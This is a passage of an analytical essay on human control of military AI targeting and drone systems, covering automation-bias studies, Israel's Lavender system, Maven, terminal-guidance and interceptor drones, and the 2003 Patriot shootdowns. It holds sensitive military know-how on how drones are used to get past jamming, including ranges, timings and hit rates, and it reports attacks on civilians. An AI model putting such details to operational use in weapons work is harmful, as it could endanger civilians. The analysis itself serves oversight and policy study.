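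These estimates account for how well people did in practice rounds, where the cadets got 77 percent right and the civilians 52 percent, barely better than guessing. The cadets also knew more about AI and took the test three years after the civilians. Military training may explain the cadets' better results, but the researchers say they cannot prove it.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds. That figure is doubtful because the number of rounds used to calculate it equals the total number of easy rounds with AI advice. The calculation therefore probably includes many rounds in which the participant already agreed with the AI and had no reason to switch.

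Participants were far more compliant in the two experiments in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). In each of 12 trials, they saw eight images for 650 milliseconds apiece, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion of the answer. The participant could then change the answer before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile. The robot had warned participants that it could make mistakes, but it actually agreed or disagreed at random.

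When the robot disagreed, the 135 people in the first experiment reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time, and the 423 people in the second, online experiment did so 67.3 percent of the time. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent in the first experiment and from 65.0 to 41.3 percent in the second. It could fall below 50 percent because participants' first answers were usually right, so a robot that contradicted them was usually wrong.

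The two sets of results are not strictly comparable, because Holbrook and colleagues counted only rounds in which the robot disagreed. But the gap is wide, and a likely reason is that the cadets had something to check the advice against. Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a briefly shown image, and those who felt least sure were the most likely to defer to the robot. They were civilians, and the task was nothing like real military procedure, but their position was similar to that of a reviewer who receives a label without the evidence behind it.

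*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI advice in pathology, found that participants relied more on the AI under time pressure, which seemed to worsen the effects of its wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera (2016) which found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying quality. As software improves and makes fewer mistakes, people may therefore become less likely to catch those that remain.

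Ignoring the machine can also kill people. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### Lavender and Maven

The most serious allegation of approval without real review concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza. Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’*, published by +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the software scored people on how likely they were to be militants and marked as many as 37,000 as suspects in the first weeks of the war. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man, and feeling like nothing more than "a stamp of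 approval". The officers also described air strikes on homes when the target was no longer there.

Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes 206 hours. Abraham's sources said the army knew from an earlier check that the software was wrong about 10 percent of the time. At that rate, about 3,700 people on the list would be wrongly marked, though the list is not a count of strikes.

The Israeli army denied that it uses AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that its analysts must independently examine whether each target is lawful under international law. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence Israeli commanders required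 before a strike. That would shift responsibility from a hurried reviewer to the commander who set the threshold, but the people on the list would be no more likely to be militants.

The information available to reviewers matters more than how long their reviews took. An Avengers alert comes with a picture of the suspected target, and 20 seconds may be enough to confirm a howitzer in an open field. A picture does not show whether someone belongs to an armed group. To check that, a reviewer would have to read the intelligence behind the score and judge whether the sources were reliable, and even four minutes would rarely be enough. If the officer's account is right, the person who approved the target knew little about him except that he was a man and the software had chosen him.

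The Maven Smart System, the American counterpart to Delta, also uses software to recognize objects in images and combine data from many sources. According to Kahn and colleagues, before 2026 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with 20 people to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had more than 2,000. They write that in the 2026 war with Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to bring information to senior commanders for decision in minutes instead of hours or days.

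Neither figure shows how carefully anyone examined a target. If a cell of 20 people on 12-hour shifts had handled the 2,000 targets that US forces attacked in 96 hours, it would have had 960 staff hours, or just under half an hour per target, for everything from identification to the choice of weapon. That could be ample for a radar that analysts had watched for months, but much too short for a building added to the list that morning.

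Andreasen complains that the American military often passes targets through several systems that do not connect. A drone crew reads out coordinates, someone sends a screenshot, and someone else types the details into the program that directs artillery. Each handoff takes time and may introduce an error, so it makes sense to remove those that only copy data. But some handoffs bring in an officer who might ask why a building is on the list. If software removes that officer along with the typing, the strike happens faster but with one fewer check.

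### How to tell whether anyone is checking

The Cipher Brief proposes a cap on how many priority alerts one person can receive in a given time. A cap of 15 an hour would allow four minutes for each alert, and at its 2024 volume, Avengers would need five reviewers on duty at all times. When alerts exceed the cap, software has to choose which ones a person sees first, and those left waiting may include a tank that is about to fire. Reviewers then have more control over each target they see but less over which ones they see. Merging duplicate alerts, which The Cipher Brief also recommends, avoids this problem as long as the software doesn't mistake two vehicles for one.

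Another of its proposals is for the software to display the reasons for its recommendations and a confidence score. The score helps only if it is accurate, meaning that about nine in ten alerts marked "90 percent" turn out to be right. Scores that were accurate last month may be wrong after the enemy changes its camouflage. People may also follow the score without considering whether it is reliable. In the West Point experiment, the advice was right or wrong at random, whatever the researchers said about the adviser's training. The cadets still switched 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing and 4.6 percent when it was still in testing. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It also shows that a reassuring label can sway people even when it has no connection with accuracy.

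Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the AI's recommendation, or showing it only on request. But their own participants had already committed to an answer before they heard from the robot, and most changed it when the robot disagreed. The idea is also a poor fit for Avengers, because the alert is meant to tell a busy operator where to look. It might work better for a commander who has time to study the evidence for a strike before seeing the software's recommendation.

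The proposal to audit how often people overrule the software runs into a problem of arithmetic. If a reviewer never rejects a correct alert, then

approval rate = 1 − (share of alerts that are wrong × share of wrong alerts that the reviewer catches)

The approval rate alone doesn't show whether the machine is accurate or the reviewer is inattentive. Suppose 10 of 1,000 alerts are wrong and the reviewer rejects only those 10. The approval rate is 99 percent. It is also 99 percent if 100 alerts are wrong and the reviewer catches only 10 of them, but in that case the reviewer has approved 90 wrong targets.

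Planted test cases can show whether reviewers are catching the software's mistakes. The army would mix in alerts that it knows to be wrong, such as old footage of a civilian truck labeled as a rocket launcher. Out of 50 such cases, a reviewer who catches nine in ten would let about five through, while one who approves everything would let through all 50. Airport security already does something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. The test should also include difficult alerts that are correct, since otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. To estimate how often the software itself is wrong, a second team could examine a random sample of real alerts, with no time limit and without knowing the first reviewer's decision.

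If one alert in 20 were such a test, 12,000 alerts a week would include 600 tests, and reviewing them at four minutes each would take 40 staff hours. The system would have to keep approved tests off the map, or someone might attack whatever was at those coordinates. Reviewers who learned to recognize the tests would be careful only with those.

Rewards could discourage people from rejecting doubtful targets. Ukraine gives drone units points for strikes that Delta confirms. A correct decision not to strike produces no video of a hit, so a unit that passes up doubtful targets may earn fewer points than one that attacks them. One way to give reviewers credit for refusing would be to plant wrong alerts as tests and count how many they catch.

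The method works best for objects like vehicles, because the army can film a truck and know that it is a truck. To use the method on a list of suspected militants, the army would need cases of people it knew for certain were not militants, with intelligence that looked as convincing as the intelligence on a real suspect.

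## Drones that complete an attack after a pilot has chosen the target

Terminal guidance software steers a drone through the last part of its flight after a pilot has chosen the target. Avengers, by contrast, finds possible targets before people decide whether to attack them. Most drones with terminal guidance are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters whose pilots wear goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. The common single-use kind carries up to 1.5 kilograms of explosive and blows up on impact.

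NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test flight outside Kyiv by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company. Dozens of military units already use its guided drone. In the test, a pilot manually flew the drone, which carried no explosive, toward an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. He selected the car, and a red flash on the monitor showed that the drone had locked on. He then let go of the control stick, and the drone flew to the car by itself.

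According to Kateryna Bondar's CSIS report on autonomy, once the pilot has locked onto a target, one algorithm follows it from frame to frame while another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline. On one widely used system, the pilot can still make small corrections while the link holds, such as steering toward thinner armor. If the link fails, the drone continues the attack. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a video feed, intercepted by Russian forces, that shows a Ukrainian drone doing this.

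This software can follow a truck without checking whether it is military, because the pilot has already made that judgment. A drone that only pursues what a pilot has marked therefore has a human in the loop and is not an autonomous weapon. Russian operators also still choose the target, and their drones are increasingly able to pursue it afterward, according to Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*.

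### Why jamming made it attractive

In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) gives statistics he collected during six months as a volunteer on a Ukrainian FPV team. Enemy jamming ended 31 percent of the team's sorties, Ukraine's own jammers ended about 3 percent, and interference from other drones ended at least 3 percent.

Pilots also lost the signal without jamming, because hills and buildings block radio waves when a drone descends toward its target. They sometimes flew the drone higher, pointed it at the target and hoped that inertia would carry it there after they lost control. Nobody could recall those drones either. Terminal guidance steered the drone through the last part of the flight, where pilots had often already lost control, and made a hit much more likely.

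The small jammers that protect valuable equipment typically work within 200 to 300 meters, according to CSIS. A drone that locks on from 500 meters away no longer needs its radio link when it enters that zone. Software on board the drone also avoids signal lag, which CSIS reports can be two to three seconds. In that time, a truck moving at 60 kilometers an hour travels 33 to 50 meters.

Some remedies for jamming leave the attack to the pilot. CSIS describes a cruise control that holds a drone's altitude, speed and direction while it crosses a jammed area. Once the link is restored on the other side, the pilot can look for a target. This helps only if the jamming covers the approach and not the target itself.

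In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it made that year. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates the large-scale use of terminal guidance to 2025 on FPV drones and 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones. A defense source told Janes that by September 2026 Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets, one of the longer-range models, in three months. Most of the Hornet strikes used AI guidance. The Hornet can also detect targets itself, so the figure shows how common the technology has become but not how often a pilot chose the target.

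### From ten drones per hit to fewer than two

The best-known figures on terminal guidance come from Bondar's March 2025 CSIS report, which states that "autonomous navigation" raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. In that part of the report, the term mainly means last-mile guidance on small, cheap FPV drones, where software flies the final approach after the operator has confirmed the target within visual range. The figures do not measure how well software chooses targets.

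These figures are also estimates from interviews, not trial results. Bondar writes that several people from different military organizations and companies agreed on them. Some of her interviewees make these systems. She does not give the number of flights, the mix of targets or the amount of jamming. A strike counts as a success if the drone lands within what operators call a "reasonable" radius, so it probably hits the tank but not necessarily its weak point.

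If each attempt has the same chance of success, independently of the others, then

average number of drones per hit = 1 ÷ success rate

At a hit rate of 10 to 20 percent, it takes five to ten drones on average to hit a target. At 70 to 80 percent, it takes between 1.25 and 1.43. CSIS similarly gives one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. It also describes strikes as "three to four times more likely to succeed", which fits only a starting rate near 20 percent. From 10 percent, the improvement would be seven- or eightfold.

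In practice the attempts are not independent, because a jammer that stops one drone will probably stop the next. Ten drones that each have a 10 percent chance of success might all fail for the same reason, while changing frequency might let several through.

Later figures start from a higher baseline. Kirichenko wrote in October 2025 that AI had raised the accuracy of Ukrainian FPV strikes from 30 to 50 percent to around 80 percent. CSIS gives the same starting range for highly skilled pilots without guidance, but only 10 to 15 percent for most missions. Guidance would therefore help an average pilot far more than an expert. *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* (2026) cites Ukrainian sources for a typical FPV effectiveness of 20 to 50 percent, with large differences between units.

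| Source | What the figure covers | Success rate | Average drones per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Strikes without autonomous navigation | 10–20% | 5–10 |
| CSIS | Strikes with autonomous navigation | 70–80% | 1.25–1.43 |
| Jajcay | One team's radio-controlled FPV drones, 2024–25 | 43% | 2.3 |
| Kirichenko | FPV drones before AI | 30–50% | 2–3.3 |
| Kirichenko | FPV drones with AI | About 80% | 1.25 |
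| *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* | FPV drones in general | 20–50% | 2–5 |

The 2026 range could be this low even though guidance had become common. If unguided drones hit 15 percent of the time and guided ones 75 percent, a force in which one drone in three was guided would average 35 percent, the middle of that range.

Jajcay's statistics allow a rough check of the 70 to 80 percent success rate that CSIS gives for guided drones. His team hit the intended target, and the charge exploded, in 43 percent of sorties. In about another 10 percent, the drone reached the target but the warhead failed. If guidance had brought every drone that the enemy jammed to its target, and the same proportion of warheads had failed, the success rate would have risen to about 68 percent, just below the CSIS range. That assumption is generous, because guidance helps only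 if the pilot finds and marks the target before the link is lost. A rate of 70 to 80 percent is plausible, but probably not for every unit.

Hitting the target also does not always disable it. In the 2026 paper's model, which uses estimated values, 72 percent of FPV drones hit an armored vehicle without special protection, and 50 percent of all the drones disable it. At that ratio, a guided drone that hits 75 percent of the time would disable such a vehicle about 52 percent of the time, or about once for every two drones. Heavily modified Russian assault vehicles have taken 10 to 15 FPV drones each, according to Ukrainian data that the paper's author saw.

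Better guidance could make civilians safer or put them in more danger, depending on what pilots choose to hit. At a 10 percent success rate, nine drones crash, miss or otherwise fail for every one that succeeds, and some of the failed drones may explode in the wrong place. At 80 percent, one drone fails for every four that succeed. But a unit with 100 drones could then make 80 successful strikes instead of 10, and it could attack in places where jamming used to keep its drones on the ground.

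### Twenty seconds beyond recall

Once the drone loses its link to the pilot, the pilot's choice to lock on to the target is the last human decision. The Fourth Law's drone steers itself for the last 500 meters. At 25 meters a second, that takes 20 seconds, during which it may be impossible for anyone to stop it.

The time between lock and impact grows as the software improves. According to CSIS, the distance at which Ukrainian drones can recognize targets has increased from 300 meters to an average of one kilometer in combat, and up to two kilometers in good conditions. At 25 meters per second, a drone would take 12, 40 or 80 seconds to cover those distances. Locking on early protects the drone from jamming, but the pilot has to choose the target from a less detailed image. An object twice as far away covers only a quarter as many pixels, and many of these drones still send low-resolution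 analog video.

A soldier can drop a rifle and raise both hands in a few seconds. The crews at the trench in the Kharkiv region could respond to the cardboard sign, but a drone following a soldier's outline without a link to its pilot would continue its attack.

In 20 seconds a civilian walking at a normal pace covers about 28 meters, enough to come out of a house and reach a truck parked outside. Attacks on moving targets take longer, so more can go wrong. If a truck drives directly away from the drone at 50 kilometers an hour, the drone needs 45 seconds to close a gap of 500 meters. By then the truck has traveled 625 meters, perhaps from an empty road into a village that was outside the camera's view when the pilot marked the truck.

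The software may also lose the truck behind some trees and lock onto a different vehicle on the other side, in which case the drone attacks something that nobody chose. A Ukrainian National Guard programmer who goes by Jack told Euromaidan Press that a successful lock often depends on how many pixels the target fills, and that detection becomes unreliable when it fills only a few. Software could break off the attack whenever the image changes too abruptly, but that would mean more misses.

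A live link would not prevent all of this. With a three-second signal delay, the pilot sees the view from a point 75 meters behind the drone, and an order to turn away in the last moments would come too late. Some pilots would not notice the civilian in the doorway. But for most of the 20 seconds, an attentive pilot would have a chance to turn the drone away, and terminal guidance without a link removes that chance.

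Artillery shells cannot be recalled either, and one fired at long range may be in the air for most of a minute. Unlike most gun crews, the drone pilot saw the target moments before the release. Jajcay could not remember his team striking any target beyond the range of mortars. At those ranges, the alternative to a guided drone may well be a mortar bomb, which also cannot be recalled. It would be odd to forbid the drone because no one can recall it for 20 seconds, yet allow the mortar.

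An artillery gunner aims at a place, and the shell lands on or near it even if the target has moved, whereas a drone pilot selects an object, such as a truck, for the drone to follow. If the truck leaves a crowded market, following it spares people whom a shell would have killed. If the truck drives into the market, the drone endangers people there, while a shell would have hit the empty road. A gunner can assess the area around the aim point before firing, but a pilot has to consider everywhere the target could go before the drone reaches it.

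Nobody can call off the attack once the link is gone, so the precautions the law requires have to come before the drone locks on to the target. In open country well behind the enemy's line, letting the drone take over a kilometer from the target may add little risk. In an inhabited village, a commander could require pilots to keep control until the drone is 200 meters from the target, which at 25 meters a second leaves only eight seconds of flight without a pilot. The commander would have to accept that jamming will defeat more of the attacks.

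### Control by cable

Pilots can keep control of fiber-optic drones despite jamming because the picture and commands travel through a cable that the drone trails. The pilot can watch the target until impact and turn the drone away at any point. Michael Carey made an exception for these drones in his Lieber Institute article on the failure of human approval. They now make up 70 percent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*.

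The cable can snag on obstacles, and the drone cannot easily double back or circle a target without tangling it, so a pilot who wants a second look may not get one even with a perfect link. But the drone can land beside a road and wait for hours, which gives the crew time to study what passes. Jajcay wrote in 2025 that a model with 10 kilometers of cable cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled drone of similar range, and that several operators he knew resisted using it. The Kyiv Independent reports that the price of cable has since soared. Fiber-optic drones still need a skilled pilot for the whole flight, so they do not help an army that is short of pilots.

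Russian units have deliberately targeted civilians with fiber-optic drones, in what people call a "human safari". Gerald Mako's *No New Rules Needed* (Lieber Institute, 2026) points out that the cable gives operators the same power to intervene and abort that Russia presents in treaty talks as a safeguard. The Institute for the Study of War notes that operators of first-person-view drones see what they are about to hit in real time. A United Nations inquiry concluded that these tactics amount to war crimes and crimes against humanity.

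Mako writes that short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, 120 percent more casualties than in the previous year. These figures cover short-range drones in general, so they do not show how many people fiber-optic drones killed or injured, and they do not support a comparison between cable and terminal guidance. They also do not show how many of the attacks were deliberate.

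The deliberate attacks are nevertheless the clearest evidence that control does not guarantee lawful use. A pilot who follows a cyclist down a street and strikes is fully in control, and more control would not save the cyclist, because the pilot wants to hit a civilian. It would make the crime easier to attribute to the pilot, who could not blame a failed link or a tracker that jumped to the wrong object. Human control protects civilians from a machine's mistakes and from changes that the machine cannot recognize, but protecting them from the pilot takes orders, discipline and prosecution.

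### What pilots think about letting software choose

Some of the pilots who would gain most from automation do not want software to choose targets. Kasper, the Ukrainian pilot, accepts AI help only after a person has identified the threat, which is nearly a description of terminal guidance. Whiskas, a pilot in the 128th Mountain Assault Brigade, told Kirichenko that algorithms should not be trusted with human lives, a view that is also compatible with terminal guidance. The makers take the same position on choosing targets, at least in public. The head of The Fourth Law's test team, who goes by Stab, told NPR that people select the targets.

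Other soldiers are keener on software that helps with the search. Radio Svoboda's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (2026) quotes someone who calls it "super" that AI can spot a target from a kilometer away and draw a box around it when the person may not have seen it. A pilot using this software might still press the button, but would be confirming the software's suggestion. The experiments on automation bias suggest that this is a weaker check than picking out a target unaided, particularly when the target is blurry on the screen and the signal is about to fail.

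Pilots also have practical reasons for doubt. Euromaidan Press found many Ukrainians, and even some Russians, uneasy about false alarms that could lead to attacks on their own side. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told the publication that in battlefield tests AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots could see, including tanks in fields. If developers set a program to report fainter matches, it will miss fewer tanks but flag more things that are not tanks. A pilot who checks every match will spend more time ruling out false alarms, but a drone that attacks by itself can kill people by acting on them.

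Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, expects his firm's next model to match the best pilots. He said the current model identifies Russian targets with more than 80 percent certainty. Even if that certainty is well calibrated, a drone that attacked at 80 percent certainty would misidentify its target about one time in five.

These are the opinions of a few people interviewed by journalists, and they do not establish what most pilots think. Pilots also have a professional interest in remaining necessary, just as developers have an interest in selling software. But pilots have knowledge that terminal guidance does not replace. The basic Ukrainian course for FPV pilots lasts about five weeks, and real proficiency can take months. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. They need much less flying practice, but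 they still have to learn to tell an enemy soldier from a farmer or a comrade in a grainy picture, and a day is very little time to learn that.

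## Interceptor drones and air defense under human supervision

The kind of software that steers a drone into a truck can also steer one into another drone. Ukraine needs this to stop the Shahed, an Iranian-designed flying bomb that Russia builds under license as the Geran and launches at Ukrainian cities in daily waves. Teams with heavy machine guns and searchlights coped at first, but they required some 50,000 people, and Russia began flying the drones above the guns' range, Jack Watling writes in RUSI's *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine's Air Defences*.

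Missiles can reach that height but are too expensive to use on hundreds of drones a day. Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council says that shooting down a Shahed with an interceptor drone costs less than 4 percent as much as using a Western missile. It also reports that Ukraine made 100,000 interceptors in a year and that more than 60 percent of their missions succeed.

### What the operator does

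Pilots fly many interceptor drones by hand. According to FPRI (2026), an American foreign policy institute, those made by General Cherry, a volunteer-driven Ukrainian company, need a pilot using goggles or a ground station.

SkyFall's P1-Sun interceptor has software that also finds the target. *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier* (JL, 2026), a repost of a New York Times report by Maria Varenikova, describes a test against a replica Shahed. The software detected the replica long before the pilot could have and marked it with a green square on the screen. The pilot flew closer until the shape was clear, ordered the interceptor to follow it and let go of the controls. When the interceptor was close enough to hit the replica, the pilot pressed a button to attack.

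Sky Hunter is a control system for several types of interceptor drone. The operator looks at a target's speed and location and decides which interceptor to use, its chief executive said in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian company reveals its new drone interception control technology* (2026). The program launches the drones and guides them to the target, and the operator flies the last few meters manually.

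The LITAVR, made by F-Drones, uses much the same terminal guidance as FPV drones. The operator visually confirms a target up to two kilometers away and presses "Intercept". The pilot can still adjust the thrust or detonate the drone remotely afterward, according to Censor.NET's *Defender Media shows video of how terminal guidance system works*. Detonating it early would call off the attack. If the drone finds no target, the pilot can make the warhead safe and bring the drone back, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *Intercepting targets at 350 km/h*.

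In July 2026 F-Drones showed a version that also takes off and chases the target by itself. The operator clicks once to launch it. RBC-Ukraine (2026) reported that a few hundred meters from the target, the drone slows down, follows it and waits for a second click before attacking. The outlet calls the drone fully autonomous but also says it keeps a human in the loop. Only the second description is accurate, because the drone does not attack until someone approves.

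Accounts of an interceptor made by the company MaXon differ but are compatible. *Next-generation interceptors*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes a system that automates 95 percent of an interception, starting with the launch, while Varenikova reports that the system cannot yet launch automatically. The likely explanation is that the operator selects a target and orders the attack, and the drone then launches, flies to the Shahed, identifies it and strikes. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defense minister, spoke of "one click" in Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator*, while DroneXL (2026) counted two buttons. In either case a person approves each attack, so the decision to attack is part of the 5 percent that MaXon has not automated. Neither Fedorov nor the ministry described a way to cancel an attack after it is approved.

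The accounts of Octopus, a British-Ukrainian interceptor, are harder to reconcile. The Cipher Brief writes that it is designed to destroy drones without a person approving each intercept, but cites no source. Watling says it uses image recognition to guide itself in the final phase. The Ukrainian General Staff, quoted in Ukrinform's *Octopus interceptor drone proves its effectiveness in combat conditions*, describes an automatic target-tracking module. Neither mentions human approval, and both descriptions fit ordinary terminal guidance. The Cipher Brief may have confused the drone's ability to steer itself with an ability to choose its own targets, or it may know of a mode the others do not mention. Ukraine is buying 8,000 of these drones, but the public evidence does not show whether a person approves each attack.

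The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy is developing ALITA, a planned battery of 64 interceptors that would require people only at the last step, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026).

| System | Status in 2026 | Last step that needs a person | Way to stop the attack after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1-Sun with AI | In combat | Order to strike, close to the target | None described |
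| Sky Hunter | Announced in January | Flying the last few meters | Pilot can turn away |
| LITAVR | In combat | Pressing "Intercept", up to 2 km away | Pilot can detonate the drone early |
| Autonomous LITAVR | Combat trials planned in July | Second click, a few hundred meters away | None described |
| MaXon | First combat use in June | Order to attack, before launch | None described |
| Octopus | In combat | Unclear, possibly choosing the target | None described |
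| ALITA | Planned | Approval at the last step | None described |

All of these systems except Octopus keep a human in the loop, but developers are working toward human supervision instead. SkyFall is testing interceptors that launch automatically when radar detects an attack. The maker of another interceptor that takes off automatically told RBC-Ukraine that one operator can run several at once.

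### Twenty seconds for a whole wave

Suppose that an interceptor's camera picks up a target two kilometers away, and that the distance between them shrinks by 100 meters every second. If several targets arrive together and one operator has to check them all, then

time per target = distance ÷ closing speed ÷ number of targets

The operator has 20 seconds for one target, four seconds each for five, and two seconds each for ten. If all 64 of ALITA's drones approached their targets at the same moment, a single operator would have about a third of a second to approve each attack. Real waves are more spread out, which gives the operator more time per target, but this calculation leaves out the time the operator needs to notice an alert and the drone needs to respond.

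The closing speed depends on the direction of approach. A propeller-driven Shahed flies at about 185 kilometers an hour. An interceptor flying at 300 would close the two kilometers in 15 seconds head-on, but would need about a minute from behind. Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 reaches 500 to 600 kilometers an hour, so the same interceptor would have eight or nine seconds head-on and could never catch it from behind. Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*, reports that faster Russian drones can cut the reaction time of mobile gun crews from about a minute to six seconds.

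An operator who decides earlier has more time but less information. If radar detects ten drones at 20 kilometers, closing at 100 meters per second, the operator has 20 seconds for each. But a radar track gives only position, speed and height, while a camera closer to the target shows its shape. Launching an interceptor also takes some of that time. Ukrainska Pravda's *Hunting Shahed and Orlan UAVs* (2026) reports that a multicopter can take off within a minute of being placed on its pad. A propeller-driven Shahed flies three kilometers in a minute.

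The autonomous LITAVR avoids this problem by matching the Shahed's speed and following it, so the operator can keep looking until the Shahed nears a city or the interceptor's battery runs low. This does not work against jets that are too fast for the interceptor to follow.

Supervision changes what happens to the targets the operator has no time to check, but it does not give the operator more time. Suppose ten Shaheds arrive together and the operator has 20 seconds to check them, at four seconds each. The operator can check five. If every attack needs approval, the other five Shaheds fly on toward the city. If the interceptors attack unless someone stops them, they attack all ten, five of them unchecked.

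### Why supervision is easier to accept in air defense

Most people would accept those five unchecked attacks, because a Shahed has nobody on board who could surrender and no civilian use. Correctly recognizing one therefore meets nearly all the legal requirements concerning the target itself, although the wreckage can still kill people below. It is also relatively easy to train software to recognize Shaheds, and SkyFall trained its software on more than 10,000 videos of interceptions.

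The defended area is also limited, because a battery protects a known place and its cheap interceptors cannot fly far from that place. Ukraine closed its airspace to civilian flights in February 2022, so an interceptor over a Ukrainian city is unlikely to meet an airliner.

Delay can lead to deaths on the ground. Watling describes how 75 Geran drones, arriving one after another, overwhelmed a Patriot, an American system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. The defenders shot down 73 of the drones, but the Patriot was still damaged. That is why The Cipher Brief favors human supervision in air defense, and the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons makes an exception for supervised defense.

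Ukrainian F-16 pilots still play an important part in shooting down jet-powered drones, commander-in-chief Mykhailo Drapatyi said in Militarnyi's *From FPV Drones to Ballistic Missiles* (2026). Some interceptor drones can climb to nine kilometers, an altitude where fighters also fly.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side. The Patriot's software classifies objects by features such as speed, height and flight path. The system can fire on an operator's order, or automatically while the operator watches and can stop it.

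Early on March 23, 2003, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait when an air defense battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery sent the coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado did not reply, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired in what they believed was self-defense and killed both men on board the jet, Kevin Main and David Williams.

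The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry (2004) found that the software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad, covering missiles from all over the world and not just those Iraq might have. The crew had trained to recognize threats but not false alarms. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the air traffic. The board concluded that if the crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

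Days later, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to the jet. On April 2, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, killing its pilot, Nathan White.

The usual account is that the software mistook White's jet for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, who helped draft the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the software was tracking a missile that did not exist. In his account, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready as a precaution. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready, and its missiles homed in on White's jet. If he is right, the crew had no chance to veto the launch, because nobody knew that making the launchers ready would fire them.

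By contrast, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was in the loop. It had a minute to decide on one target, three times as long as in the 20-second example, and still approved a mistaken attack.

US Patriot batteries fired on only 11 targets, and two of them, about 18 percent, were friendly aircraft. Those two shootdowns were rare relative to the number of flights, at about one in 20,000. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition flights and nine ballistic missile attacks. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, even a very low error rate can produce many false alarms for each real attack.

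Most of what radar detects over Ukrainian cities at night may well be Russian, which makes automatic fire much safer there. Near the front, an interceptor that attacked whatever looked like a drone would destroy many of Ukraine's own drones.

### Why the crews trusted the system

After the war, the head of the US Army's air defense school, Major General Michael Vane, asked for a study of how Patriot crews worked with their system. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on the Patriot since the 1970s, led it and later described what he learned in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

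Hawley found that automation had changed the operators' job and that they were unprepared for the new one. They had gone from tracking and identifying aircraft to watching software do it, and people are bad at staying alert when almost nothing happens. Vane described the work as nearly 24 hours of boredom followed by a minute of panic.

Testers had known for years that the Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, and software changes never completely fixed the problem. Yet the Army taught crews to trust the system, so their trust was not simply carelessness. Their training relied on routine drills, which can prepare a crew to fire quickly at a real missile but not to recognize a false alarm.

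The Defense Science Board also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It accepted that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system, but no such attacks came in 2003. For the conditions of that war, it recommended giving operators more control and changing the software, displays and training.

### Rules that a commander sets in advance

The US Navy's Aegis system, which defends cruisers and destroyers, can also fire automatically, but commanders have much more control over when it does. According to Scharre, a ship's officers write rules, called doctrine statements, that set how the system treats an object based on features such as its speed, height and direction. For example, they could let the ship fire automatically at fast, low-flying missiles heading for it but require a person's approval to attack anything that might be an aircraft. The crew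 can still intervene, and they can block all firing with a key-operated switch.

Officers can prepare these rules when they have time to think. They can also test them, and change them when the ship moves to another region. A rule that makes sense in the open ocean during a war could be disastrous near a busy airline route. In the Tornado case, the software applied generic criteria for missiles, and the crew had a minute to work out that those criteria did not fit the aircraft.

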